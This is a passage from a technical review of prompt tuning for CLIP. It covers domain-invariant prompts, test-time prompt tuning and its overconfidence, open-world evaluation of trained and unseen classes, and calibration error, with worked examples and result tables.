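Both methods clearly beat zero-shot CLIP with every encoder. With ViT-B/16, they improve on all seven datasets, and CoOp gains 12 points on human actions. These gains are larger than those on the ImageNet variants, but the comparison is unfair because each prompt was trained on the same subject matter it was tested on. Without accuracy on familiar backgrounds, it is also impossible to tell how much of the gain remains when the backgrounds change.

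CoOp has a slightly higher average than CoCoOp with three of the four encoders. This weakens the conclusion that Zhou and colleagues drew from the ImageNet variants, that prompts which depend on the image generalise better to new domains. But with ViT-B/16, CoCoOp is ahead on four of the seven datasets, by up to 1.5 points, and CoOp's average is higher because it leads by 3.7 points on cars, 2.0 on aircraft and 1.9 on actions. Adjusting the prompt to the image may help with artistic style and not with background, but these differences are too small to show it.

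### Training a prompt to ignore the domain

The ImageNet tests provide training images in only one style. When the training images come in several styles, a method can also learn from style labels. Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2026), in *Domain-Invariant Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, extend CoOp to do this and call their method DiCoOp. Each training image has a class label, such as "dog", and a domain label, such as "cartoon". The aim is to learn a context that is useful for recognising the class but not the domain.

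Each image goes through the model twice. In the class pass, the context vectors come before the class names, as in CoOp. In the domain pass, the same vectors come before the domain names, and CLIP predicts which domain the image belongs to. A component called a gradient reversal layer leaves these predictions unchanged but multiplies their gradient by −λ during backpropagation. Gradient descent then makes the domain predictions worse. The combined loss is

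L(v) = L_class(v) − λ · L_domain(v)

where v stands for the context vectors and λ sets the strength of the second aim.

Suppose that, for one number in the context vectors, the gradient is 0.5 for the class loss and 0.3 for the domain loss. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the two gradients partly cancel. Two versions of DiCoOp avoid this by splitting the 16 context vectors in half. The class pass updates one half, with a gradient of 0.5 in this example, and the domain pass updates the other, with −0.3. At test time, both halves come before the class names, and the model no longer needs domain labels.

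Khoee and colleagues trained on three domains of Mini-DomainNet, a dataset with 126 classes, and tested on the fourth. They used ViT-B/16 and 16 images per class:

| Method | Clipart | Painting | Sketch | Real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 83.5 | 80.3 | 76.6 | 88.7 | 82.3 |
| DiCoOp, shared context | 83.8 | 81.9 | 78.6 | 89.7 | 83.5 |
| DiCoOp, domain half first | 83.9 | 83.2 | 79.8 | 91.1 | 84.5 |
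| DiCoOp, class half first | 84.1 | 82.7 | 80.0 | 91.2 | 84.5 |

They also tested it on PACS, which has seven classes in four styles, using ResNet-50 and 1 to 16 images per class from each training domain. The split versions did best overall, and the shared context sometimes did worse than CoOp.

It is unclear whether invariance explains these gains. Because the context is split, only eight vectors learn from the class labels, while CoOp trains all 16. Zhou and colleagues had already found that shorter contexts perform better under domain shift, so CoOp with eight vectors would have been a useful comparison. The results also lack a zero-shot CLIP baseline, so we cannot tell whether either method improves on a hand-written prompt.

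DiCoOp's method also has a problem. It trains only the context vectors, so an image's vector still encodes whether the image is a sketch. In ordinary domain-adversarial training, a separate classifier keeps learning to detect the domain while the rest of the network learns features that make this harder. DiCoOp has no such classifier, so it can increase the domain loss just by confidently predicting the wrong domain, even though a prompt that consistently labels sketches as paintings and vice versa still distinguishes between them.

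### The best results of 2026

Recent methods have raised the averages on both tests, though by different amounts. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Tuning for CLIP on the Pretrained Manifold*, present ManiPT, which adds each tuned vector h to its frozen counterpart z and classifies with the result:

f = (z + h) / ‖z + h‖

ManiPT combines each tuned vector with the same vector before tuning, for both images and texts. The two vectors have the same length, so the combined vector lies exactly halfway between them. If tuning turns a vector by 40°, the vector that the model uses turns by only 20°. ManiPT also penalises distance from frozen CLIP's image vectors and from the vectors of class descriptions written by a language model.

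In *Guided Prompt Evolution for Vision-Language Models Adaptation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) present EvoPrompt, which uses no outside descriptions. It generates the prompts for all layers from one shared set of vectors and adds a new low-rank update in every epoch. Later training can change the strength of earlier updates but not their direction, which should prevent it from overwriting what was learned earlier.

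The table adds ProCAP, which Abbas and colleagues developed from MaPLe. It also adds MMRL and MPCLe, two methods from their comparison. MPCLe builds a prompt for each image from a learned collection of vectors.

| Method | ImageNet | Ten other datasets | Four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaPLe (2022) | 70.72 | 66.30 | 60.27 |
| PromptSRC (2023) | 71.27 | 65.81 | 60.65 |
| MMRL (2025) | 72.03 | 67.25 | 60.59 |
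| MPCLe (2026) | 71.33 | 67.02 | 60.86 |
| EvoPrompt (2026) | 72.10 | 67.41 | 60.83 |
| ManiPT (2026) | 72.92 | 68.04 | 61.88 |
| ProCAP (2026) | 72.14 | 70.02 | 60.58 |

Judging these differences requires knowing how much results vary between runs. Most published figures for this variation come from the test on unseen classes. For ProCAP, Abbas and colleagues report ±0.31 points on the average over eleven datasets. If this is a standard deviation and other methods vary as much, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.25 points, so a lead of less than half a point is weak evidence that one method is better.

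Accuracy varies more on single datasets. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an average variance in accuracy of 1.55 for CoCoOp and 0.57 for KgCoOp on the unseen classes of nine datasets, or standard deviations of roughly 1.2 and 0.8 points. The runs by Marouf and colleagues varied even more on EuroSAT.

Cross-dataset transfer could be steadier, because training on 16,000 images reduces the effect of chance. But all ten results come from the same prompt, so one unlucky training run can affect many of them. A rerun of CoCoOp on this test averaged 64.63%, 1.1 points below the published figure, and more than half of the difference came from EuroSAT.

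By this standard, PromptSRC, MMRL, MPCLe, EvoPrompt and ProCAP are indistinguishable on the ImageNet variants, because their scores are within 0.3 points of each other. ManiPT's one-point lead over MPCLe is probably real. Its lead over TAC, a 2025 method that adds task information to the prompt and averages 61.63%, is too small to tell whether it is real.

ProCAP's two-point lead over ManiPT on the ten other datasets is too large to be noise of this kind, but it is puzzling and needs independent replication. ProCAP beats MMRL by 8.3 points on DTD, 6.3 on UCF101 and 4.6 on EuroSAT, yet has no advantage over PromptSRC on the ImageNet variants. Abbas and colleagues start their prompts from templates written for each dataset, such as "a centered satellite photo of a" for EuroSAT. If the transfer test also used these templates, part of the lead would come from the hints they contain. Those hints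 could explain the gain on EuroSAT but hardly the gain on DTD, where a hint adds only 0.3 points to zero-shot CLIP.

Newer methods carry their gains over to new image styles no better than PromptSRC did in 2023. ManiPT gains 6.2 points on ImageNet and 4.7 on its variants, a ratio of 0.76, the same as PromptSRC's. The ratio is lower for EvoPrompt (0.68) and ProCAP (0.63).

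## Can a prompt be adapted on the test images themselves?

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) adjusts the prompt to each test image as it arrives, without any labels, whereas the methods described so far finish learning before testing begins. On the ImageNet variants, TPT works about as well as PromptSRC's prompt, which needs 16,000 labelled images. But TPT makes the model overconfident, and methods that don't change the prompt can match its accuracy.

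### How TPT works

Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, begin each time with the prompt "a photo of a" and take these steps:

1. Make 63 randomly cropped copies of the test image. With the original, this gives 64 views.
2. Classify every view and compute the entropy of each prediction.
3. Keep the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, about six.
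4. Average the class probabilities of these views.
5. Change the four context vectors by one gradient step that lowers the entropy of the average.
6. Classify the original image with the new prompt, then reset the prompt for the next image.

The entropy of a prediction p is

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Here is an example with three views and three classes, in which TPT keeps two views:

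| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 (kept) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| View 2 (kept) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| View 3 (dropped) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.10 |
| Average of kept views | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Possible average after the update | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

View 3 might be a crop that missed the animal. The update favours "cat" because the average prediction already did. If the animal is a dog, the update makes the prediction worse.

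Shu and colleagues reported these accuracies with ViT-B/16, except for the last figure in the bottom row, which comes from Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*:

| Prompt | ImageNet | Four variants | Ten other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, plain | 66.73 | 57.20 | 63.58 |
| CoOp | 71.51 | 59.28 | 63.88 |
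| TPT | 68.98 | 60.81 | 65.10 |
| TPT, starting from CoOp's prompt | 73.61 | 62.83 | 63.91 |

On the ImageNet variants, TPT adds 3.6 points on average whether it starts from the plain prompt or from CoOp's, so its benefit adds to CoOp's. Its largest gain from the plain prompt is 6.9 points, on ImageNet-A. On the ten other datasets, TPT only matches hand-written prompts that contain a hint about the dataset, which average 65.15%. Starting from CoOp's prompt doesn't help on these datasets. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, found the same with ResNet-50, where TPT reached 57.80% from the plain prompt and 57.12% from CoOp's.

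### Does the prompt need to change?

*What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (Sukumar and Thayasiyam, 2026) measured how much each stage of this procedure contributes to accuracy on ImageNet-A. Selecting the confident views added 18.94 points and averaging them added 2.13, while the gradient step lowered accuracy by 0.03 points.

In their experiments, the final prediction is the average over the kept views. TPT's final prediction is the one for the original image, so the other views can affect it only through the gradient step. The step therefore has an effect in TPT, but using the average directly is simpler and works at least as well on ImageNet-A. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran more than 20 methods in one code base. ZERO, which takes a vote over the confident views and trains nothing, scored 56.08% on ImageNet-A, against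 52.12% for TPT. With 20 gradient steps instead of one, TPT reached 56.1% but took 15 times as long.

Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), in *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models*, had already questioned the need for prompt learning at test time. Their training-free method, MTA, finds the point around which the views' image vectors cluster and classifies that point. In the reruns by Huang and colleagues, MTA scored 0.9 points higher than TPT on the ImageNet variants and 0.1 points lower on the ten other datasets.

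A better way to choose views could help. Sukumar and Thayasiyam looked at images where the averaged prediction was wrong but at least one view was right. These made up 49% to 73% of all errors. On these images, a correct view had lower entropy than an incorrect one about half the time, no better than chance. Selecting views by entropy classified 20.15% of them correctly, compared with 17.17% for random selection and 84.03% for a selector given the correct label. The 84.03% is probably too high a target, since one of 64 views can be right by luck.

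They then ranked views partly by how much of the image each crop contained. This improved accuracy on 14 of 15 datasets, by one point on average, but they used labels to tune two settings and did not tune the entropy baseline. *Dual-Modality Anchor-Guided Filtering for Test-time Prompt Tuning* (2026) also criticises entropy because it does not account for meaning, and selects views by comparing them with text and image reference vectors.

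### Confident mistakes

Sukumar and Thayasiyam also derived the gradient of TPT's loss. For view j, gradient descent pushes the score of class c by an amount proportional to

Σ_c′ p_jc · p_jc′ · log(p̄_c / p̄_c′)

where p_j is that view's prediction, p̄ is the average over views, and the sum runs over the other classes. The sign of each term depends only on which of the two classes the average ranks higher. Even a tiny lead is therefore enough to set the direction. A view that is completely certain contributes nothing, because one of the two probabilities in every product is zero. TPT's filter thus tends to keep the views with the least influence on the update.

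Choi and colleagues found that entropy minimisation made the model more confident even when it was wrong, lowering entropy by an average of 0.50 for images it classified correctly and 0.44 for those it got wrong. On DTD, the average confidence in wrong answers was 61%. Across ten datasets, TPT raised accuracy from 63.41% to 64.62%, but the calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) rose from 4.67 to 11.67 points. When TPT started from CoOp's prompt, the calibration error was 18.36 points.

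TPT can also replace a right answer with a more confident wrong one. *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which CLIP recognises a petunia with 40% confidence, and TPT changes the answer to "garden phlox" with 91% confidence.

Resetting the prompt after each image keeps a bad update from affecting later ones. When Huang and colleagues removed the reset, TPT's accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and ended near 3%. Early mistakes altered the prompt, and later updates reinforced those mistakes. *CAMA* (2026) traces this kind of collapse to a bias in CLIP's predictions that entropy minimisation amplifies, and proposes a loss that discourages the model from assigning every image to the same class.

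Several methods try to keep TPT's accuracy without its overconfidence. Choi and colleagues replace the entropy loss with the KL divergence between the views' averaged prediction and the prediction for the original image. In the example above, the original image's prediction would move towards the average of 65% for "cat", and going higher would not reduce the loss. They also sharpen confident predictions and soften uncertain ones before averaging them. Entropy then fell by 0.25 for correct answers and rose by 0.14 for wrong ones. The calibration error dropped to 3.65 points, below zero-shot CLIP's, and accuracy was 65.71% (65.37% in their ablation).

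Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, change only the starting prompt, choosing one in a flatter region of the loss, where small changes to the prompt have little effect. They report better calibration and accuracy with no extra computation during testing. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) instead corrects the confidence after adaptation. If adaptation has lowered the entropy of an image's prediction, it raises the softmax temperature until the entropy returns to zero-shot CLIP's level. This doesn't affect accuracy, because the ranking of the classes stays the same, but it also removes any confidence the model gained for good reason.

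### D2TPT

Song and colleagues try to correct the predictions before sharpening them. Their method, D2TPT, adds learned offsets to the text and image vectors that CLIP's encoders output, so it is only loosely a prompt method. The text vectors combine general templates with class descriptions written by GPT-4.

D2TPT also keeps a memory of earlier test images. For each class, it stores up to three image vectors, choosing those whose predictions have the lowest entropy and using the model's own predictions as labels. A new image gets a higher score for a class if it resembles the images stored for that class. D2TPT then takes one gradient step on three entropy terms. The first uses the memory-corrected predictions, the second gives more weight to views that resemble each other, and the third compares image and text vectors from before and after the offsets.

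D2TPT averages 65.25% on the ImageNet variants and 68.93% on the ten other datasets, which is 4.4 and 3.8 points more than TPT. Much of this lead remains without the parts that correct bias. With the memory and the two extra loss terms removed, the method still scores 64.57% and 67.08%, presumably because of its richer text prompts and the offsets. The memory adds 1.2 points on the ten datasets but only 0.25 on the variants.

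D2TPT gets the petunia right, with 98% confidence. It still minimises entropy, so a mistake that survives the correction can become just as confident.

### One image or a stream

TPT, ZERO and MTA use only the current image. D2TPT also learns from earlier test images, so it has information about the dataset that TPT lacks. Sheng and colleagues call the first setting episodic and the second online. Comparisons between the two need the same caution as comparisons with methods that train on unlabelled images.

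Most stream methods work much like TIP-Adapter, with CLIP's predictions in place of labels. In the version that Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations*, describe, the score of class c for an image vector z is

s_c = z · w_c + α exp(−β(1 − z · f_c))

where w_c is the class's text vector, f_c is the mean of its stored image vectors, and α and β are fixed settings. When the memory for a class is full, a new image replaces the stored one with the highest entropy.

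Liang and colleagues found that the share of correctly labelled images in the memories of earlier methods fell as testing went on. Their method, ReTA, gives each class three text vectors, which vote on each image. When the vectors disagree, the image gets a higher entropy score and is less likely to stay in the memory. ReTA also trains the text vectors during testing. Voting alone adds 0.6 points on the ten datasets, and voting and training together add 1.6.

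The table compares published averages with the reruns by Huang and colleagues, which are lower for all the adaptation methods with both figures:

| Method | Learns from | Variants, published | Variants, rerun | Ten datasets, published | Ten datasets, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | Nothing | 57.20 | 57.20 | 63.58 | 63.76 |
| TPT | One image | 60.81 | 59.91 | 65.10 | 64.99 |
| TPS (offsets to text vectors) | One image | 64.15 | 63.01 | 66.95 | 65.17 |
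| TDA (memory) | Stream | 63.89 | 58.50 | 67.53 | 66.49 |
| DPE (memory and offsets) | Stream | 64.43 | 62.25 | 69.40 | 66.08 |
| OnZeta (class frequencies and image averages) | Stream | | 59.86 | | 69.39 |
| D2TPT | Stream | 65.25 | | 68.93 | |
| ReTA | Stream | 66.07 | | 71.37 | |

TDA scores 5.4 points lower on the variants when rerun, perhaps partly because the published version uses richer text prompts. D2TPT and ReTA also use several prompts per class, and their results may drop similarly.

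In the reruns, adapting on a stream of test images helps most on the ten other datasets, where OnZeta leads the best single-image method by 4.2 points. A method can learn how forests and pastures differ in EuroSAT from hundreds of satellite photographs, but it learns little about this from crops of one. OnZeta scores 57.95% on EuroSAT, compared with 42.04% for TPT. EuroSAT also accounts for 81% of TDA's lead over TPT. On the ImageNet variants, where CLIP already recognises the classes well, TPS does best with a single image.

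A stream method also depends on the order of the images. Huang and colleagues tested streams in which images of the same class tended to arrive together, as they might from a real camera. Most methods performed close to zero-shot CLIP and got worse as the grouping became stronger.

### The cost per image

TPT is slow because each update sends the prompts for all classes through the text encoder and back. The total running times that Liang and colleagues list for ImageNet work out to about 0.01 seconds per image for zero-shot CLIP, 0.11 for TDA, 0.19 for ReTA and 0.72 for TPT. TPT takes 0.21 seconds per image on ImageNet-A, which has 200 classes instead of 1,000. Huang and colleagues measured peak memory use of 0.75 GiB for zero-shot CLIP, 1.34 for TDA and 3.80 for TPT. The slowest method they tested was DiffTPT, which creates extra views with an image generator and takes 21 seconds per image.

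### Shifting the patch grid

*PPOM* changes neither the prompt nor any other part of the model. ViT-B/16 cuts an image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, so moving the image by a few pixels changes which pixels share a square and can change the prediction. PPOM classifies the original image and eight copies shifted by half a square (8 pixels) horizontally, vertically or diagonally, with reflected pixels filling the gaps at the edges. It averages the class scores before the softmax:

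s = ¼ (s_original + s_horizontal + s_vertical + s_diagonal)

Each of the last three terms is an average over two horizontal, two vertical or four diagonal shifts. PPOM uses every view, so it needs no confidence filter. It also carries no information from one image to the next.

The average gains are small but consistent. In the test on unseen classes, PPOM raised the harmonic mean H by 0.58 points for CoOp, 0.46 for KgCoOp, 0.55 for PromptSRC and 0.62 for MMRL, and average accuracy rose on both base and unseen classes. With prompts learned on ImageNet, accuracy on the ten other datasets rose by 0.4 to 0.6 points. For MMRL, a plain average of the nine views gave 0.29 of the 0.62 points. The rest came from weighting the views, which gives the original image a quarter of the total weight instead of a ninth.

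It is unclear whether the patch grid is the reason. Averaging over slightly different views often helps image classifiers, and the experiments do not include shifts of a full 16 pixels, which would leave the grid's alignment unchanged. With CoOp on ImageNet, PPOM takes about 0.027 seconds per image, far less than TPT, even allowing for different hardware.

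## What happens when trained and unseen classes are mixed, and is the model's confidence reliable?

The standard test on unseen classes lets the model choose only among the names of those classes, which make up half of the total. When photographs of trained and unseen classes are mixed, the model has to choose among all the class names.

### What separate scoring hides

Suppose a prompt tuned on cats and dogs must also recognise foxes and wolves. The table shows the similarity between four images and the four class names:

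| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Wolf | Answer within the correct half | Answer among all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | Cat | Cat |
| Dog | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.25 | Dog | Dog |
| Fox | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.23 | Fox | Dog (wrong) |
| Wolf | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.29 | Wolf | Dog (wrong) |

When the two halves are tested separately, accuracy is 100% on each, so the harmonic mean H is also 100%. Accuracy falls to 50% when all four names are available, because the model generally scores the base names, cat and dog, too high. Subtracting 0.05 from every cat and dog score would correct both mistakes without changing H, so H does not measure this kind of bias.

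Zhou and colleagues included a small mixed test in the CoCoOp paper, where each method chose among all of a dataset's classes. Average accuracy over the eleven datasets was 65.22% for zero-shot CLIP, 65.55% for CoOp and 69.13% for CoCoOp, so CoOp gained almost nothing over CLIP from its 16 labelled images per base class. When base and new classes are tested separately, the two accuracies average 71.8%, 73.0% and 76.1% respectively, so mixing the classes lowers each method's accuracy by about seven points. The harmonic mean of the separate accuracies (H) gives much the same ranking as the mixed test, with CLIP and CoOp level and CoCoOp about four points ahead.

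### DeCoOp: first the group, then the class

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoOp*, made the mixed test their main one and called the task open-world prompt tuning. (The first author is Zhi Zhou, whereas Kaiyang Zhou led the CoOp and CoCoOp papers.) They split each prediction into two steps:

P(class | image) = P(group | image) × P(class | group, image)

Tuning improves classification among base classes, but zero-shot CLIP is often better at telling whether an image belongs to a base or an unseen class, and at classifying unseen classes. The simplest version of the framework therefore combines the two models. Zero-shot CLIP first chooses among all the class names. Its answer is kept if it is an unseen class; otherwise, the tuned prompt chooses among the base classes. With CoOp as the tuned prompt, mixed accuracy rose to 68.03%, compared with 63.92% for zero-shot CLIP and 65.57% for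 CoOp alone in the same experiments.

A theorem supports this design. The cross-entropy of the full prediction is the sum of one term for the group and one for the class within the group. The theorem assumes that zero-shot CLIP's expected group term is at most ε and its class term at most δ. It also assumes that the tuned prompt's class term on base images is at most δ − Δ. If a share α of the test images comes from base classes, then

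zero-shot CLIP's cross-entropy ≤ ε + δ

the combination's cross-entropy ≤ ε + δ − αΔ

For example, with ε = 0.5, δ = 0.8, Δ = 0.4 and equal numbers of base and unseen images, the bounds are 1.3 and 1.1. The theorem assumes that tuning helps on base classes, and it compares upper bounds on cross-entropy, which do not determine accuracy. The proof also multiplies the two probabilities, whereas the method switches between the two classifiers.

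The experiments also differ from the theorem in that the tuned prompt presumably chose among all the names, not only the base names as the proof assumes. The combination raised accuracy on unseen-class images from 65.49% to 68.15%. This could not have happened if the tuned prompt chose only among base names, because every unseen-class image that reached it would have been misclassified.

The full method, DeCoOp, replaces zero-shot CLIP's decision about the group with three trained detectors. Training has no images of unseen classes, so each detector holds out some base classes and treats them as unseen. Its loss is

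L = cross-entropy + max(0, 0.4 + E_base − E_held-out)

E_base is the average entropy of the detector's predictions for the remaining base classes, and E_held-out is the average for the held-out ones. If these are 0.3 and 0.5, the second term is 0.2. The term is zero once E_held-out exceeds E_base by at least 0.4, which trains the detector to be uncertain about classes outside its training set. Each base class is held out by at least one detector. A standard algorithm then finds the score that best separates the two groups of training images, and this score becomes the threshold at test time.

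Each detector also has its own classifier, which learns from the labels of images that the detector assigns to the base group and stays close to zero-shot CLIP's predictions on the rest. At test time, the prediction comes from the classifier whose detector gives the highest score, or from zero-shot CLIP if all three scores are below the threshold.

The table gives averages over the eleven datasets with ViT-B/16. An image's base score is the highest probability the model assigns to any base class. The last column, AUROC, is the probability that a random image from a base class has a higher base score than a random image from an unseen class. Guessing would give 50%.

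| Method | H | Mixed accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 70.84 | 63.92 | 80.67 |
| Zero-shot CLIP, averaged templates | 71.65 | 65.39 | 81.65 |
| CoOp | 72.14 | 65.57 | 75.81 |
| CoCoOp | 74.72 | 67.67 | 78.72 |
| SHIP (uses a generator of synthetic prompts) | 72.26 | 64.51 | 80.71 |
| CoOp combined with zero-shot CLIP | 74.82 | 68.03 | |
| DeCoOp | 76.13 | 69.69 | 91.57 |

CoOp and CoCoOp separate trained from unseen classes less well than zero-shot CLIP, while DeCoOp separates them much better. DeCoOp's advantage in mixed accuracy is smaller. It beats the simple combination by 1.7 points, but it also uses averaged templates for its zero-shot predictions, and those templates alone improve CLIP by 1.5 points. Zhi Zhou and colleagues also tried interpolating between the tuned prompt and the original one. This method reached 69.26% without a detector, less than half a point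 below DeCoOp.

The baselines also score lower than in the CoCoOp paper. Zero-shot CLIP is 1.3 points lower, probably because its prompts lack hints about the dataset. The plain prompt's published scores average 63.9% over the same datasets. CoCoOp is 1.5 points lower, so DeCoOp's two-point lead over it shrinks to 0.6 points against the original result.

DeCoOp is much faster than CoCoOp but slower than CoOp. It took 132 seconds to classify the Food101 test images, compared with 712 for CoCoOp and 51 for CoOp.

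### When H and mixed accuracy disagree

H can rise while mixed accuracy falls. With CLIP ViT-B/32, SHIP raised H from 67.13 to 69.25 but lowered mixed accuracy from 60.36% to 59.91%. The gap is clearer on OxfordPets with ViT-B/16, where H rose from 92.93 to 94.44 and mixed accuracy fell from 88.03% to 86.78%. At such high values of H, the ordinary average of the separate base and unseen accuracies must also have risen, so the loss must come from confusion between base and unseen classes.

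SHIP's AUROC on OxfordPets improved slightly, from 92.66% to 93.30%. This suggests a general bias towards one group of names, as in the cat and dog example, because such a bias can leave the ranking of the images almost unchanged.

The opposite case is weaker evidence. On DTD, CoOp raised mixed accuracy from 44.56% to 48.18%, while H fell slightly, from 57.32 to 57.22. In the CoCoOp paper, CoOp gained a lot on DTD's base classes and lost a lot on the unseen ones, which also raised the ordinary average but lowered H. The disagreement between mixed accuracy and H on DTD may therefore have little to do with confusion between the two groups of classes.

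### Measures that do not depend on the mixture

Mixed accuracy depends on how many test images come from each group. If 90% come from base classes, a method that favours base names will score well. *OpenworldAUC* (2025) introduced a measure of the same name that avoids this problem. It is the probability that, for one base image and one unseen image drawn at random, the model classifies each correctly among the classes in its own group and the detector gives the base image the higher base score.

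The values are low because all three conditions must hold. If the conditions were independent, with probabilities of 85%, 77% and 95%, OpenworldAUC would be 62%.

*Rethinking Open-world Prompt Tuning* (Li, Wang and Zhang, 2026) argues that this single number does not show whether a method is better at adapting to base classes or generalising to unseen ones. The paper adds two measures based on the same pair of images. Opt-a requires the correct class only for the base image, and Opt-g only for the unseen image. Both still require the correct ranking, so a better detector raises both, and neither measures classification alone.

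They also criticise trained detectors for needing a lot of time and memory, and propose ERF, which needs no training. ERF uses the tuned model to compute zero-shot-style probabilities over all the class names, then derives two scores from them, the highest probability of any base class and the sum of all base-class probabilities. For example, if an image gets 40% and 35% for two base classes and 25% for an unseen class, the highest base probability is only 40% because the probability is split between the two base classes. Their sum is 75%, which is better evidence that the image belongs to the base group.

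The sum is never smaller than the maximum, so ERF first puts the two on a common scale. It replaces each score with the share of test images that score no higher, giving the ranks r_sum and r_max. It then combines them:

score = (E_all · r_sum + E_group · r_max) / (E_all + E_group)

E_all is the entropy over all classes, and E_group is the entropy of the choice between base and unseen classes. Each is divided by its largest possible value. The rank based on the more certain prediction therefore gets more weight. In the example, E_all is 0.98 and E_group is 0.81, so the sum gets 55% of the weight.

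On a model adapted with Skip Tuning, ERF reached an average AUROC of 95.26%. The trained detector from GMoP, the method proposed with OpenworldAUC, reached 90.92%. Two older detectors that need no training, NegLabel and MCM, reached 86.06% and 77.04%. ERF was best on all eleven datasets, but FGVCAircraft accounts for 45% of its lead over GMoP.

The gains in OpenworldAUC are smaller:

| Tuned model | MCM | NegLabel | GMoP's detector | ERF | ERF with merging |
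|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMoP | 53.05 | 54.57 | 60.38 | 60.45 | 63.34 |
| TCP | 55.56 | 56.99 | 61.84 | 63.07 | 65.15 |
| Skip Tuning | 57.43 | 59.87 | 64.12 | 65.75 | 67.16 |

Skip Tuning with ERF scores 81.45 on Opt-a and 74.71 on Opt-g, so it is still weaker at generalising to unseen classes. Changing the detector from MCM to ERF improves Skip Tuning by 8.3 points. On GMoP's own model, however, ERF is practically no better than GMoP's trained detector, which does better on six of the eleven datasets.

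ERF also ranks each image against the whole test set, so it cannot score a single photograph without a reference collection. The scores change with the proportion of base images in that collection. A user must then choose a threshold, and OpenworldAUC does not evaluate that choice. Li and colleagues do not report mixed accuracy at a fixed threshold, so their results do not show how many images the model would classify correctly.

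The last column of the table adds a method that improves classification within each group. It retrains the last six layers of the image encoder and, for unseen classes, adds predictions based on class descriptions from GPT-3. Li and colleagues also average the retrained weights with the original ones, but only on datasets where the unseen classes' text vectors are, on average, no further from each other than from those of the base classes.

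This rule fits the four datasets for which they show details. For example, under the rule, the weights should be averaged for FGVCAircraft but not for EuroSAT. Averaging raised accuracy on unseen classes from 36.79% to 39.15% on FGVCAircraft and lowered it from 80.65% to 75.92% on EuroSAT. However, they seem to have found the rule from results on the same datasets, so it needs testing on others.

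### Measuring whether confidence is reliable

The detectors above rely on class probabilities, and so does anyone who wants to check doubtful predictions by hand. These probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, the model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of images:

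ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of images in bin k and N is the total. Take ten images in two bins:

| Images | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 4 | 80% | 20 points |
| 5 | 90% | 3 | 60% | 30 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 25 points. Overall confidence (75%) and accuracy (70%) differ by only five points, because the model is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the second. ECE counts both kinds of error without distinguishing them. It also does not measure accuracy, since a poor classifier with suitably low confidence can have an ECE of zero.

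Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, measured ECE for seven tuning methods on the eleven datasets. They found that tuned models tend to be underconfident on base classes and overconfident on unseen ones. One might expect the reverse, since the model has labels only for the base classes. The last column of the table shows the results of a correction that they propose:

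| Method | ECE, base | ECE, unseen | ECE, unseen, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 3.58 | 4.43 | |
| CoOp | 2.95 | 13.84 | 7.00 |
| CoCoOp | 3.71 | 6.29 | 4.82 |
| MaPLe | 2.76 | 5.77 | 4.61 |
| ProDA (learns a distribution of prompts) | 5.11 | 4.27 | 3.99 |
| KgCoOp | 5.83 | 4.36 | 4.32 |
| ProGrad | 5.76 | 4.22 | 3.74 |
| PromptSRC | 3.76 | 3.84 | 3.63 |

CoOp is by far the worst calibrated method on unseen classes, with an ECE above 26 points on DTD and FGVCAircraft, though only 1.83 on OxfordPets. KgCoOp, ProGrad and PromptSRC, which stay close to the frozen model, are slightly better calibrated on unseen classes than zero-shot CLIP. KgCoOp also trained for 200 epochs with 16 context vectors, so long training alone does not explain CoOp's poor calibration.

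On base classes, KgCoOp and ProGrad have about twice CoOp's calibration error. Their constraints probably keep confidence near zero-shot CLIP's while accuracy rises well above CLIP's, which makes them underconfident.

The problem also occurs without prompt tuning. FLYP, which retrains both of CLIP's encoders, has an average ECE of 13.27 on unseen classes, almost as high as CoOp's. Tuning a prompt on test images by minimising entropy also causes overconfidence, as the previous section showed.

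These results come from the standard split, with base and unseen classes scored separately. They do not measure how reliable the model's confidence is when it must choose among base and unseen classes together.

### Correcting confidence after tuning

The usual correction, temperature scaling, uses held-out labelled images to choose a new softmax temperature. For a prompt-tuned model, these images come from the base classes, where the model is often underconfident. The correction then raises confidence on all classes, including the unseen ones, where it may already be too high. For ProGrad, temperature scaling increased ECE on unseen classes from 4.22 to 10.25.

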